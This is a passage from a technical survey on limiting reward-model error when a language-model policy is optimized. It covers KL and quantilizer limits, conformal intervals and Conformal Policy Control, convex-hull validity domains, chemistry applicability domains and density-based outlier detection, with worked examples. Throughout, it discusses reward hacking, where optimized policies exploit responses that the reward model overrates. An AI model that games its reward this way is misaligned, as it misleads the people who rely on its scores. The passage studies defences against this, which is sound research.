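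Over a long task, a policy's KL divergence from the imitator can become negligible per action. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that the person will follow some simple rule from now on. It then assigns a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 to any sequence that follows the rule, however long. A policy can therefore follow the rule forever with a total divergence of at most 9.2 nats, which over 1,000 actions is less than 0.01 nats per action. The danger is greatest in unprecedented situations, where the imitator has the least evidence for ruling anything out.

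Stronger divergences also help here, but only partly. A policy that always follows the rule can have a chi-squared divergence as high as about 10,000. A 1 percent quantilizer that chooses the whole sequence at once could follow the rule at most 1 percent of the time if only that hypothesis produces the sequence. Both figures depend on how little probability the imitator gives to behavior the person would avoid, and measuring divergence from the imitator cannot show whether that probability is too high.

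### Which policy produced the ratings?

All of these limits are on distance from a policy, whereas a checked region depends on ratings. The ratings can justify such a limit only if they came from that policy and the learned reward's error on them is small. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance there, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. An error of 20 percent of the variance justifies assuming a correlation of 0.8. Song and colleagues also assume, for their main results, that the rated responses came from the reference policy.

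If a model other than the reference wrote the rated responses, a policy's density ratio to the rated data is its ratio to the reference multiplied by the reference's ratio to the rated data. A policy whose ratios to the reference stay below 100 can have ratios of nearly 5,000 to the rated data if the reference produces some responses 50 times as often as they appear in that data. Conformal methods can calibrate a ratio limit from held-out ratings, but it also matters which model wrote the responses in the held-out set.

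In the running example, suppose the raters saw responses from an older model that produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The optimized policy is still 1.10 nats from the reference policy, but its coverage coefficient is about 49 relative to the rated data, compared with 5 relative to the reference policy. If C's score is off by $e$ and the others are right, the root-mean-square error on held-out ratings of the older model's responses is $0.1e$. On ratings of the reference policy's own responses, it would be $0.32e$. The optimized policy's average error is $0.7e$ in both cases.

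## Conformal guarantees computed from held-out ratings

Quantilizers and divergence penalties each need a setting whose right value, under the theorems behind them, depends on quantities that a developer rarely knows. Conformal methods calculate the limit from held-out ratings. Their guarantees hold for a finite number of ratings and do not require the raters' judgments to be linear or to change gradually, but they do rely on an assumption about how the held-out and new responses were produced.

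### An interval from 99 ratings

Split conformal prediction needs a trained reward model and some ratings that played no part in training it. Suppose people gave numerical ratings to 99 held-out responses. The developer computes the model's error on each one, as the absolute difference between score and rating, and sorts the errors. For an error rate $\alpha$ of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because

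$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90.$$

The interval for a new response is its score plus or minus this threshold.

The proof is a counting argument. Assume that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the new rating when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens exactly 90 percent of the time. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for general $n$ and $\alpha$, the coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, but the errors are then large and the intervals wide.

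The interval is for the rating a person would give, including that person's inconsistency. Computing it requires numerical ratings. If raters only compare pairs, nobody observes the true gap between two scores, so the developer can check only whether the model picked the same winner as the raters.

### Optimization breaks exchangeability

Held-out responses from the reference policy are exchangeable with new responses from the same policy, but not with those from an optimized one. In the three-response example, suppose the learned scores of A and B are within 0.2 of the raters' scores, while C has a learned score of 3.74 and a rater score of 0.69. With a permitted error rate of 20 percent, the threshold is the 80th smallest of 99 held-out errors. Only about 10 of the 99 responses are C, so the threshold is almost certainly 0.2 or less. The intervals miss about 10 percent of the reference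 policy's responses, which is below the permitted rate, but they miss 70 percent of the optimized policy's responses.

A miss is a nonnegative loss, so the quantilizer bound applies. For a fixed threshold, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of the largest density ratio, which is 7 here, and it grows by exactly that much.

### Weighting the held-out errors

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed a repair in 2019. If the developer knows the density ratio $w$ between the new distribution and the old one, each held-out error can count in proportion to its ratio. The weights are

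$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + w_{\text{new}}}, \qquad p_\infty = \frac{w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_j w_j + w_{\text{new}}}.$$

The weight $p_\infty$ is assigned to an infinite error that stands in for the unknown error on the new response. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. This threshold restores the guarantee as long as raters would judge a given response the same way whichever policy generated it.

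Suppose the 99 held-out responses are 59 of A, 30 of B and 10 of C, with ratios of 1/6, 2/3 and 7. The weights of the held-out errors add up to 99.8. For a new response C, the ten earlier C's have 66 percent of the total weight, and the infinite error has 6.6 percent. At an error rate of 20 percent, the threshold is now C's error of 3.05, and the interval of 3.74 ± 3.05 just reaches the true score of 0.69. At an error rate of 5 percent, the interval contains every possible rating, because the infinite error's 6.6 percent of the weight is more than the 5 percent allowed.

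Large ratios therefore make the intervals uninformative. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so their sum is usually near $n$, and the interval becomes infinite once $w_{\text{new}}$ exceeds about $n\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. With 1,000 ratings and a 10 percent error rate, that limit is 111. A response whose ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, needs roughly 200,000 ratings for a finite interval. The coverage coefficient $C$ roughly measures the information lost to weighting, since $n$ weighted ratings are about as informative as $n/C$ unweighted ones. In the example, 99 weighted ratings are about as informative as 20 unweighted ones.

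Taufiq and colleagues adapt the method to off-policy prediction, which predicts the outcome of a new policy from records of an old one. Their interval depends only on the context, so it can be computed before the policy's action is known. For a language model, it would be an interval for the rating of the policy's next reply to a prompt. The weight is the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the new and old policies, each averaged over the actions that policy might take. This ratio usually has to be estimated, and the guaranteed coverage falls by half the average absolute error in the weights. If that average error is 0.1, guaranteed coverage of 90 percent falls to 85 percent.

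In a synthetic test with 5,000 calibration points, intervals that ignored the change of policy covered 90 percent of outcomes at no shift and 85 percent at the largest shift. The weighted intervals stayed at 90 or 91 percent and grew about 10 percent longer. On a web-search ranking data set, ignoring the shift instead raised coverage from 91 to 96 percent, because the new policies led to outcomes that were easier to cover. A change of policy therefore does not always make uncorrected intervals too narrow, but there is reason to expect that it will with a learned reward, because optimization selects responses that the reward model overrates.

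In tasks with many steps, density ratios multiply across steps. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) notes that weighting whole runs becomes inefficient as they get longer. It offers a method for runs of unlimited length, but the method's coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

### When the ratings help choose the policy

Simple weighting assumes that the new policy was fixed before anyone looked at the held-out ratings. That is reasonable if the developer trains on one set of ratings and calibrates on another, but not if the same ratings also guide the optimizer. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues with formalizing this problem in 2022 as feedback covariate shift, in work on designing biological molecules. In that work, a model learns from measured molecules and an algorithm uses the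 model to propose a new one, so the new input depends on the old data. The corrected weight of a data point reflects how likely the algorithm would have been to propose that point had it learned from all the others. The 2022 method handles one round of design, and later work extends it to many.

These corrections give valid intervals for a policy chosen in advance, but using the intervals to choose the policy creates a new bias. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies, each on its own 100 ratings, and every policy breaks a given rule 12 percent of the time. The chance that at least one shows eight violations or fewer is about 95 percent, and the policy with the fewest will look safest even though all 20 have the same violation rate.

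The same bias affects choices between responses. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that coverage for each action separately does not imply coverage for the action chosen. If ten responses all deserve a score of zero, and each has a lower bound that is independently too high 10 percent of the time, then at least one bound is too high 65 percent of the time. Whenever that happens, the response with the highest lower bound has a false bound. A developer therefore cannot simply use separate conformal intervals as the margins in the pessimism proof, which needs a confidence set that holds for all responses at once.

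Zheng and Jin propose policy-coupled coverage, which requires coverage only for the action that the decision rule picks. The rule picks the action whose interval has the best worst case. Their two-stage weighted procedure achieves this coverage with finite data, and they tested it in simulations and on an email-marketing experiment. The procedure assumes a fixed, finite list of actions, so it suits a choice among a few marketing emails better than open-ended text.

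### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues let the held-out data determine how far a policy may move. The method starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average loss is at most a tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$ that nobody has tested. The loss can be anything between 0 and $B$ that someone can measure on a response, such as whether it contains a false claim. The constrained policy caps the optimized probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe ones and rescales them to sum to one:

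$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy in the example serves as the safe policy here. With $\beta = 2$, the cap leaves A and B at 0.1 and 0.2 and cuts C from 0.7 to 0.2. These sum to 0.5, so rescaling gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. C is now four times as likely as under the safe policy, because the cap allows twice the safe probability and rescaling doubles that. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimized policy.

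To estimate the loss at each $\beta$, the method weights the held-out losses $\ell_i$ by the density ratios $w_i$ of the constrained policy. It also adds an unseen response with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss:

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}.$$

Suppose C always breaks a rule, with a loss of 1, and A and B never do. The table uses the same 99 held-out responses as before.

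| Cap $\beta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Largest density ratio | True violation rate | Estimate $\hat R(\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 1.7 | 17% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.5 | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 4 | 40% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 7 | 70% | 72% |

The search starts at the smallest cap and moves up until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of 30 percent, this happens at $\beta = 2$, so the search returns $\beta = 1$. At 10 percent, the allowance for the unseen response pushes even the safe policy's estimate above the tolerance, so the method falls back on the safe policy.

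The direction of the search matters because the loss may not rise steadily with $\beta$. Conformal risk control, an earlier method which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this issue by assuming that its loss never rises as the control setting becomes more cautious. It picks the least cautious setting at which the average held-out loss, counting one extra case at the maximum loss, is at most $\alpha$. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 99 ratings and a 10 percent error rate, the rule permits nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest error.

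Without that assumption, a cautious setting could fail while a more aggressive one passes. Starting from the most cautious setting helps but is not enough. Prinster and colleagues construct three loss functions for which calibrating on any two selects the setting where the third is at its maximum, making the expected loss 1.5 times the tolerance.

Their theorem therefore includes a stability term. If $\hat\beta$ is the selected cap, then

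$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the average relative change in $\hat\beta$ when one held-out case replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the guaranteed loss is 0.335. The paper describes the method as enforcing the user's tolerance, but strictly the theorem enforces the tolerance plus this term. A developer can drop ratings one at a time to see how much the cap moves, although $\epsilon$ itself is an average over data sets that nobody has collected.

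Capping the density ratio ensures that changing $\beta$ by some factor changes no response's probability by more than that factor. The proof therefore needs no empirical assumption about how smoothly the loss varies, but it does assume that prompts keep coming from the same distribution.

One can sample from the constrained policy by drawing responses from the optimized policy and accepting each with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$ until one is accepted. At $\beta = 2$, this always accepts A and B and accepts C two times in seven, so half of all draws are accepted. One can also draw from the safe policy and accept with probability $\min(1, \pi_t/(\beta\pi_0))$, but at $\beta = 2$ this accepts only a quarter of draws. Drawing from the safe policy is more efficient when $\beta$ is below 1. Neither method requires retraining, so a developer can change the tolerance after deployment.

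### Which weights are exact

The theorem assumes exact weights, but after several rounds in which each policy depends on earlier data, computing them requires a sum over every possible ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead replace the sequence of past policies with a single mixture and treat each past response as an independent draw from it. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ as the largest weight in a sample of proposed responses, which can miss a rarer response with a larger weight. Their multi-round experiments therefore test an approximation of the certified method.

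In the first round there is only one past policy, so the mixture is exact. For a single prompt, the rescaling factor also cancels from $\hat R(\beta)$, and no unscaled weight can exceed $\beta$. A developer could then use $\beta$ in place of the estimated maximum and lose only a little efficiency. With many prompts, the factor varies by prompt, and the developer has to estimate it.

### Experiments on claims, records and sequences

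Prinster and colleagues tested their extension of conformal risk control on medical question-answering, without a constrained policy. They used about 4,850 questions from four collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. The method deletes claims below a confidence threshold, and its loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. This loss can rise as the threshold rises. If the most confident of four claims is the only false one, deleting the other three raises the false share from 25 to 100 percent.

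The average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target at all 20 tolerances tested, from 0.5 to 10 percent. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two other methods with guarantees. Because a language model supplied the labels, the guarantee is about agreement with that model.

The active-learning experiment used constrained policies. A model began with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, from data sets on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. Without the constraint, it favored unusual records, which an artificial rule marked as likely to be infeasible. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the violation rate stayed at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the constraint.

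The third task is closest to language-model training. A transformer with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function that imitates protein design scored them. The researchers trained the model for 20 rounds with direct preference optimization. More than 80 percent of its samples soon became infeasible without control, whereas with control the infeasible share tracked the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted, but tolerances that high would be useless for limiting a chatbot's harmful replies.

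A further test compared the method with a standard constrained optimizer on a two-dimensional problem with a tolerance of 40 percent. The standard optimizer exceeded the tolerance at all three temperature settings, while the method stayed well below it.

These results show that the cap can keep a measurable failure rate near a target even under strong optimization. None of the experiments optimized a reward model trained on human ratings, and in the sequence task a program could check feasibility exactly.

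### A rated loss or the reward model's error

A bound on a rated loss is different from a bound on the reward model's error. If the loss is whether raters find a response harmful, the guarantee limits how often the deployed policy produces responses they find harmful, even if the reward model is wrong about every response. For many purposes this guarantee is more useful, since it is about the policy's behavior and does not depend on the reward model.

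To certify the reward model, a developer can use its error as the loss. The method accepts any bounded loss, including the absolute difference between score and rating, capped at some maximum. Suppose that in the example the scores of A and B are exact, C's error is 3.05, and errors are capped at 4. With a tolerance of 1, the search estimates an average error of 0.84 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.33 at $\beta = 2$, so it again returns $\beta = 1$. That policy's average learned reward is 1.63, so with a tolerance of 1 its true average must be at least 0.63, apart from the stability term. The true average is 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy. This guarantee comes close to what a checked region is meant to provide, but it applies only to the policy's average, not to individual scores.

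### Conformal intervals inside reward training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal intervals to decide how much each score should influence training. Its reward model predicts quantiles that divide the possible ratings into equally likely bands. Held-out ratings determine how many neighboring bands the interval must contain, and the interval is the narrowest run of that many bands. Responses with more spread-out predictions therefore get wider intervals, whereas the basic method uses the same margin for every response.

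Pan and colleagues then use the intervals to modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In their illustration, a bloated answer scores 20 and a good concise one scores 8, in a group that averages 9. GRPO therefore pushes the policy toward the bloated answer and slightly away from the good one. They treat interval width as noise and shrink the updates from responses with wide intervals. This is milder than pessimism, because an overrated response with a wide interval still scores above the average, so the policy still moves toward it, only more slowly.

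The method provably achieves the target coverage on average if the data are exchangeable. As the data grow, its coverage also provably approaches the target for nearly every individual response, provided that the calibration and test samples are independent draws from one distribution, the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones, and the ratings of each response have a single peak. But the intervals are needed for responses from a policy in training, which violate the first of these three assumptions.

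The reported experiments are all offline. The researchers ranked test responses by interval width and measured accuracy on the half with the narrowest intervals. On the HelpSteer data set, the model explained 54 percent of the variance in ratings for that half, compared with 53 percent for the best rival method and 36 percent for a model without uncertainty estimates on a random half. Interval width therefore helps identify accurate predictions for familiar responses. The researchers say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they leave broader tests of policy training to future work and concede that severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable.

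*Range-GRPO* (October 2026) makes the same criticism of that calibration and weights its own intervals by density ratios. This addresses the right problem, but very large ratios still make the intervals very wide.

### Deciding case by case

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, September 2026) applies conformal methods to deciding who should receive a treatment. Its rule limits the probability of treating a person who would have been better off without the treatment. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so the method uses a randomized experiment to build observable stand-ins for harm. It turns these into a p-value for each new person and treats only those whose p-value is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any outcome model, but it requires yes-or-no outcomes and a new person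 from the same population as the experiment.

A developer could use a similar rule to decide when to replace the reference policy's response with an optimized one. This is easier in one respect than deciding whom to treat, because raters can compare both responses to the same prompt. But they would have to make those comparisons on the new policy's own responses. The limit $\alpha$ also applies to the share of all cases harmed, treated or not, so if $\alpha$ is 5 percent and the rule treats 10 percent of people, up to half of those treated could be harmed.

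### Averages and individual cases

The finite-sample guarantees above are all marginal, meaning that they hold on average over both prompts and the random choice of held-out ratings. Coverage of 90 percent overall can mean 99 percent on nine-tenths of prompts and 9 percent on the rest. With 99 held-out ratings, the coverage that a particular threshold achieves has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer may get 85 percent instead of 90.

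Under a conditional guarantee, the interval for each individual response would contain its rating with 90 percent probability. Taufiq and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that no method can achieve this exactly without further assumptions, unless its intervals are uninformative. The held-out data would look the same whether raters loved or hated a response unlike any they had rated, just as rated points don't determine a reward function elsewhere. An interval valid in both cases must contain both ratings and, by the same reasoning, every other possible rating.

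A developer can get coverage for each group of prompts, such as medical or coding prompts, by calibrating on each group separately, but each calibration then has fewer ratings. With nine ratings in a group, the threshold for a 10 percent error rate is the largest of the nine errors, and with eight the interval is infinite. The developer also has to define the groups beforehand, so an optimizer can find weak spots within a group.

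### Behavior the safe policy never produces

No weighting can certify behavior that the safe policy never produces, because the held-out data contain no losses for it. Conformal Policy Control gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under $\pi_0$. Language models give every text some probability, so in practice the protection comes from the cap on the density ratios between the constrained policy and the safe one. Suppose the safe policy produces some harmful kind of response once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 ratings will almost certainly contain no example, and the weighted held-out losses will then include no harm from it. If the rescaled density ratios stay below 4, the deployed policy produces it at most four times in a million draws.

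The same cap prevents the policy from moving to a new and better kind of response in one round. It can get there only over several rounds, with people rating each constrained policy's output before the next cap is set relative to that policy. The ratios multiply from round to round, as in a series of trust-region updates, but here each step must pass a test on ratings of the previous policy's output.

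## Tests of hulls and density estimates against known answers

Unlike conformal methods, which need ratings of responses from a known policy, a hull or a density estimate needs only the positions of the rated points. But its guarantees depend on assumptions, such as linearity, that real data may violate. On problems with known answers, researchers can check whether a model is more accurate inside the hull or high-density region than outside it.

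### Optimizing a learned function near its data

In constraint learning, a branch of operations research, a developer fits a model to data and then searches for the input with the best predicted value. As with reward models, the search tends to end where the model is too optimistic. A validity domain is a constraint that keeps the search near the data. (Some authors call it a trust region, but it limits distance from data, not from another policy.)

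The simplest domain is a box, which lets each input range between its smallest and largest observed values. For the three rated points used earlier, (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the box includes the corner (4,4), far from all the data. The convex hull, which Courrieu proposed for neural networks in 1994, excludes that corner. Maragno and colleagues later enlarged the hull by a fixed margin so the search can go slightly beyond the data.

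Two other domains can exclude empty areas in the middle of the data. A one-class support vector machine places a smooth bump on selected data points and accepts a new point if the weighted sum of the bumps there is high enough. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly, one input at a time, until each point is alone. Isolating an unusual point takes few splits, so Shi and colleagues (2024) accept a point only if isolating it takes more than a set number of splits in every tree.

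Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, add the function's value as an extra coordinate. If $f(x_i)$ is the observed value at $x_i$ and $\hat f$ is the learned function, the search may return $x$ only if

$$(x, \hat f(x)) \in \text{conv}\{(x_1, f(x_1)), \dots, (x_N, f(x_N))\}.$$

Their illustration minimizes $f(x) = (x-1.75)^2$. Observations at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3 have values 0.56, 0, 0.25 and 1.56, and the best-fitting line is about $0.5x - 0.41$. Within the ordinary hull, which runs from 1 to 3, the line is lowest at $x = 1$, where it predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull is a quadrilateral around the four observations, and the point (1, 0.09) lies below it. Inside the quadrilateral, the line is lowest at $x = 1.375$, where it predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. The prediction error falls from 0.47 to 0.14. Neither search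 does as well as returning the observation at 1.75, which is the true minimum.

Applied to a reward, this rule would forbid any response whose predicted score exceeds the highest rating in the data. That would remove the most extreme overestimates, but the model could never predict an improvement on the best-rated example, even where one exists.

### Results on functions with known values

Zhu and Burer tested the domains on seven standard functions with between 2 and 10 inputs. They sampled 500, 1,000 or 1,500 points, either uniformly or from a normal distribution around the true minimum, and added one of three levels of noise, including none. With three kinds of model and 100 random seeds, they ran 37,800 experiments. The main measure was the gap between predicted and true values at the point the optimizer chose, which corresponds to a reward model's error on an optimized response. The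 table gives the median gap under uniform sampling, scaled so that the box's gap is 1.

| Function | Convex hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

With normal sampling, the extended hull had the smallest median error on all seven functions. But it beat the ordinary hull in only a little over 60 percent of single runs, and in some of the others its error was up to about 100 times the ordinary hull's.

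The ordinary hull hardly helped on Beale and Peaks. Both functions have only two inputs, and the hull of 500 uniform points covers about 97 percent of a square, so it excluded little of the box. On Beale, the models explained about 90 percent of the variance at ordinary test points, but the optimizer still found overoptimistic predictions among the data, which a region drawn around the inputs alone cannot correct. The extended hull removed 91 percent of the median error on Beale because it also restricts the predicted value.

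No choice of region can make a model accurate if it has learned little. On the Rastrigin function, the neural network explained only 4 percent of the variance on ordinary test points. Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 1,500 made little difference to the errors under any of the domains.

Enlarging the extended hull usually reduced the gain. On Beale, a margin of 5 percent of the search space's diameter raised the relative error from 0.09 to 0.83, and a 10 percent margin raised it to 0.99. But on Qing, the 5 percent margin reduced the error from 0.41 to 0.31.

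Another 900 experiments used a function with 20 inputs. The hull's median error was 9 percent of the box's, and the extended hull's was 1 percent. The conditions were favorable because the function was a smooth bowl and the samples were centered on its lowest point. But with a reward model, the best responses may be rare ones at the edge of the data. Twenty inputs are also far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in a language model's representation, where nearly every new point falls outside the hull. The results therefore support validity domains for problems with a few well-chosen inputs, but provide little evidence about hulls around representations of text.

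### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Lower prediction error does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In another test, Zhu and Burer had an optimizer set the prices of two products to maximize revenue, with a cap on total demand. The model had to learn how demand depends on price. The table gives median errors over 10,000 runs, again relative to the box.

| Domain | Error in predicted demand | Violation of the demand cap | Error in revenue | Distance from the best prices |
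|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Isolation forest | 0.67 | 0.66 | 3.81 | 4.97 |
| Extended hull | 0.16 | 0.11 | 10.81 | 16.92 |

The extended hull made predictions more accurate and violations smaller, but it moved the prices much farther from the optimal ones. Zhu and Burer consider this worthwhile, since a plan that breaks the cap cannot be optimal in reality. For a reward model, the corresponding drawback is that the policy may miss better responses.

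The extended hull took little computing time in the main experiments. With a neural network, the median solution time was 0.39 seconds for the extended hull, 0.23 seconds for the ordinary hull, and 24 seconds for the isolation forest, which also took 40 seconds to set up. With 20 inputs, the isolation forest was too slow to test. Zhu and Burer did not test the one-class support vector machine, whose region standard solvers for such problems cannot represent.

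Their case study sets avocado prices in eight regions of the United States, using a demand model fitted to sales from 2015 to 2022. With only a price limit of $2.00, the optimizer charged the limit in seven of the eight regions, far from most observed prices, and predicted a weekly profit of $45.84 million. The predicted profit fell to $39.51 million with the box, $38.02 million with the hull and $32.54 million with the extended hull. The last figure is close to the average revenue of $31.10 million in an ordinary off-peak week, though revenue and profit are not directly comparable. Nobody knows what these prices would have earned. The fall in predicted profit is not evidence of greater accuracy, because each of the three domains lies inside the one before, so the predicted maximum could not have risen.

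### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have long compared regions of this kind on real measurements. Their quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its molecules. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted principles that require a model for regulatory use to have a defined applicability domain, the set of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.

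A common measure is leverage. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the descriptors of the training compounds, the leverage of a new compound $x$ is

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

Leverage is large in directions where the training compounds vary little. A typical rule flags compounds whose leverage is more than three times the training average. The pessimistic deduction for linear rewards uses the square root of nearly the same expression as leverage, with differences between responses in place of descriptors.

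Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, tested several ways to define a model's applicability domain on two models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms. Each model used five descriptors and 378 training compounds. One test set of 95 compounds came from a random split of the same data, and another of 108 came from a different collection. The table covers the first model. The error gap is the root-mean-square error outside the domain minus the error inside, in log units of accumulation. A useful domain has a positive gap.

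| Domain | Same source: share outside | Same source: error gap | Other source: share outside | Other source: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0% | none outside | 1.8% | +1.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the center | 6.3% | −0.17 | 4.6% | +0.16 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbors (city-block) | 7.4% | +0.03 | 10.2% | +0.94 |
| Convex hull | 23.2% | −0.05 | 28.7% | +0.37 |
| Kernel density | 30.5% | +0.16 | 42.6% | +0.37 |

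Mahalanobis distance, which measures much the same thing as leverage, expresses distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between descriptors. Kernel density estimation adds up bumps, one centered on each training compound.

The hull excluded nearly a quarter of the test compounds from the same source, and the model predicted these slightly better than the rest. Most of the domains worked better on the other collection, where the compounds differed more from the training set. But the gaps depend on few cases. Nearest-neighbor distance put only 11 compounds outside, and three compounds whose values the model badly underestimated contributed much to the improvement from several methods. For the second model, the compounds farthest from the center by Mahalanobis distance had smaller errors than the others in both test sets.

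The kernel density domain was the most restrictive, excluding 30 percent of compounds drawn at random from the same pool as the training set. One likely reason is that each training compound raises the estimated density at its own position, so a threshold based on training compounds is too strict for new ones. Setting the threshold on held-out compounds, as conformal methods do, avoids this bias.

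Density can still be informative when researchers tie it to measured error. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied kernel density to models that predict material properties, and found that materials unlike the training data had larger prediction errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) explains that they counted a model as out of its domain where its error was worse than a naive model's, and then showed that a density threshold could predict where this happens. That later work set such thresholds for 33 material properties. A similar test for a reward model would compare its errors with those of a model that always predicts the average rating.

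### Distance and confidence

A model's confidence often identifies its mistakes better than distance from the data does. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on ten chemical data sets with six types of classifier. For every type, each confidence measure had a better average rank than each distance measure. With random forests on one data set about heart toxicity, the best confidence measures scored 0.86 and the best distance measure 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A compound near the boundary between two classes is hard to classify even if the training set contains many similar ones, and its distance from the data does not reflect that difficulty.

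Those were ordinary test compounds, though, not ones chosen for high confidence. *PROFIS*, a method for designing new molecules, searches for those that a classifier is most confident are active. It therefore measures reliability by similarity to the three nearest training molecules rather than by the classifier's confidence. The same difficulty arises with reward models, because a large score gap means high confidence under the Bradley–Terry model.

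*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* finds no universally accepted way to define the domain, despite decades of comparison. About 37 percent of the thyroid-toxicity models it covers had no explicitly defined domain.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Density estimates can fail badly on images. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihood to photographs from SVHN, a set of house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. A threshold on likelihood would have accepted the house numbers and rejected some of the new CIFAR-10 photographs.

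One explanation is that the house-number images vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. In many dimensions, the density can be highest in the middle even though data almost never fall there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If these were independent standard normal variables, nearly every sample would be about 55 units from the center, and the density at the center would be around $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample. So a plain gray image could have a very high density without resembling any real photograph. Another explanation is that likelihood depends heavily on simple properties, such as smoothness, that have little to do with an image's subject.

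Some later methods divided the likelihood by that of a second model trained to capture background patterns, or corrected it for how well an image compresses. Others tested for typicality, rejecting likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. These changes helped on the original examples, but each requires choosing a background model, compressor or test statistic. The experiments measured only whether a model could recognize images from outside its training distribution, not whether a classifier or reward model made mistakes on them. High next-token probabilities may also be unreliable evidence that text lies within the support, because repetitive text can be highly predictable.

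### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for overoptimized responses in a compressed representation inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, first turns a prompt and response into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and then computes the score from that list alone. During training it adds random noise to the numbers and pays a penalty for the information they carry. The objective to maximize is

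$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \mathcal N(0,I)) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, \mathcal N(0,I))\big],$$

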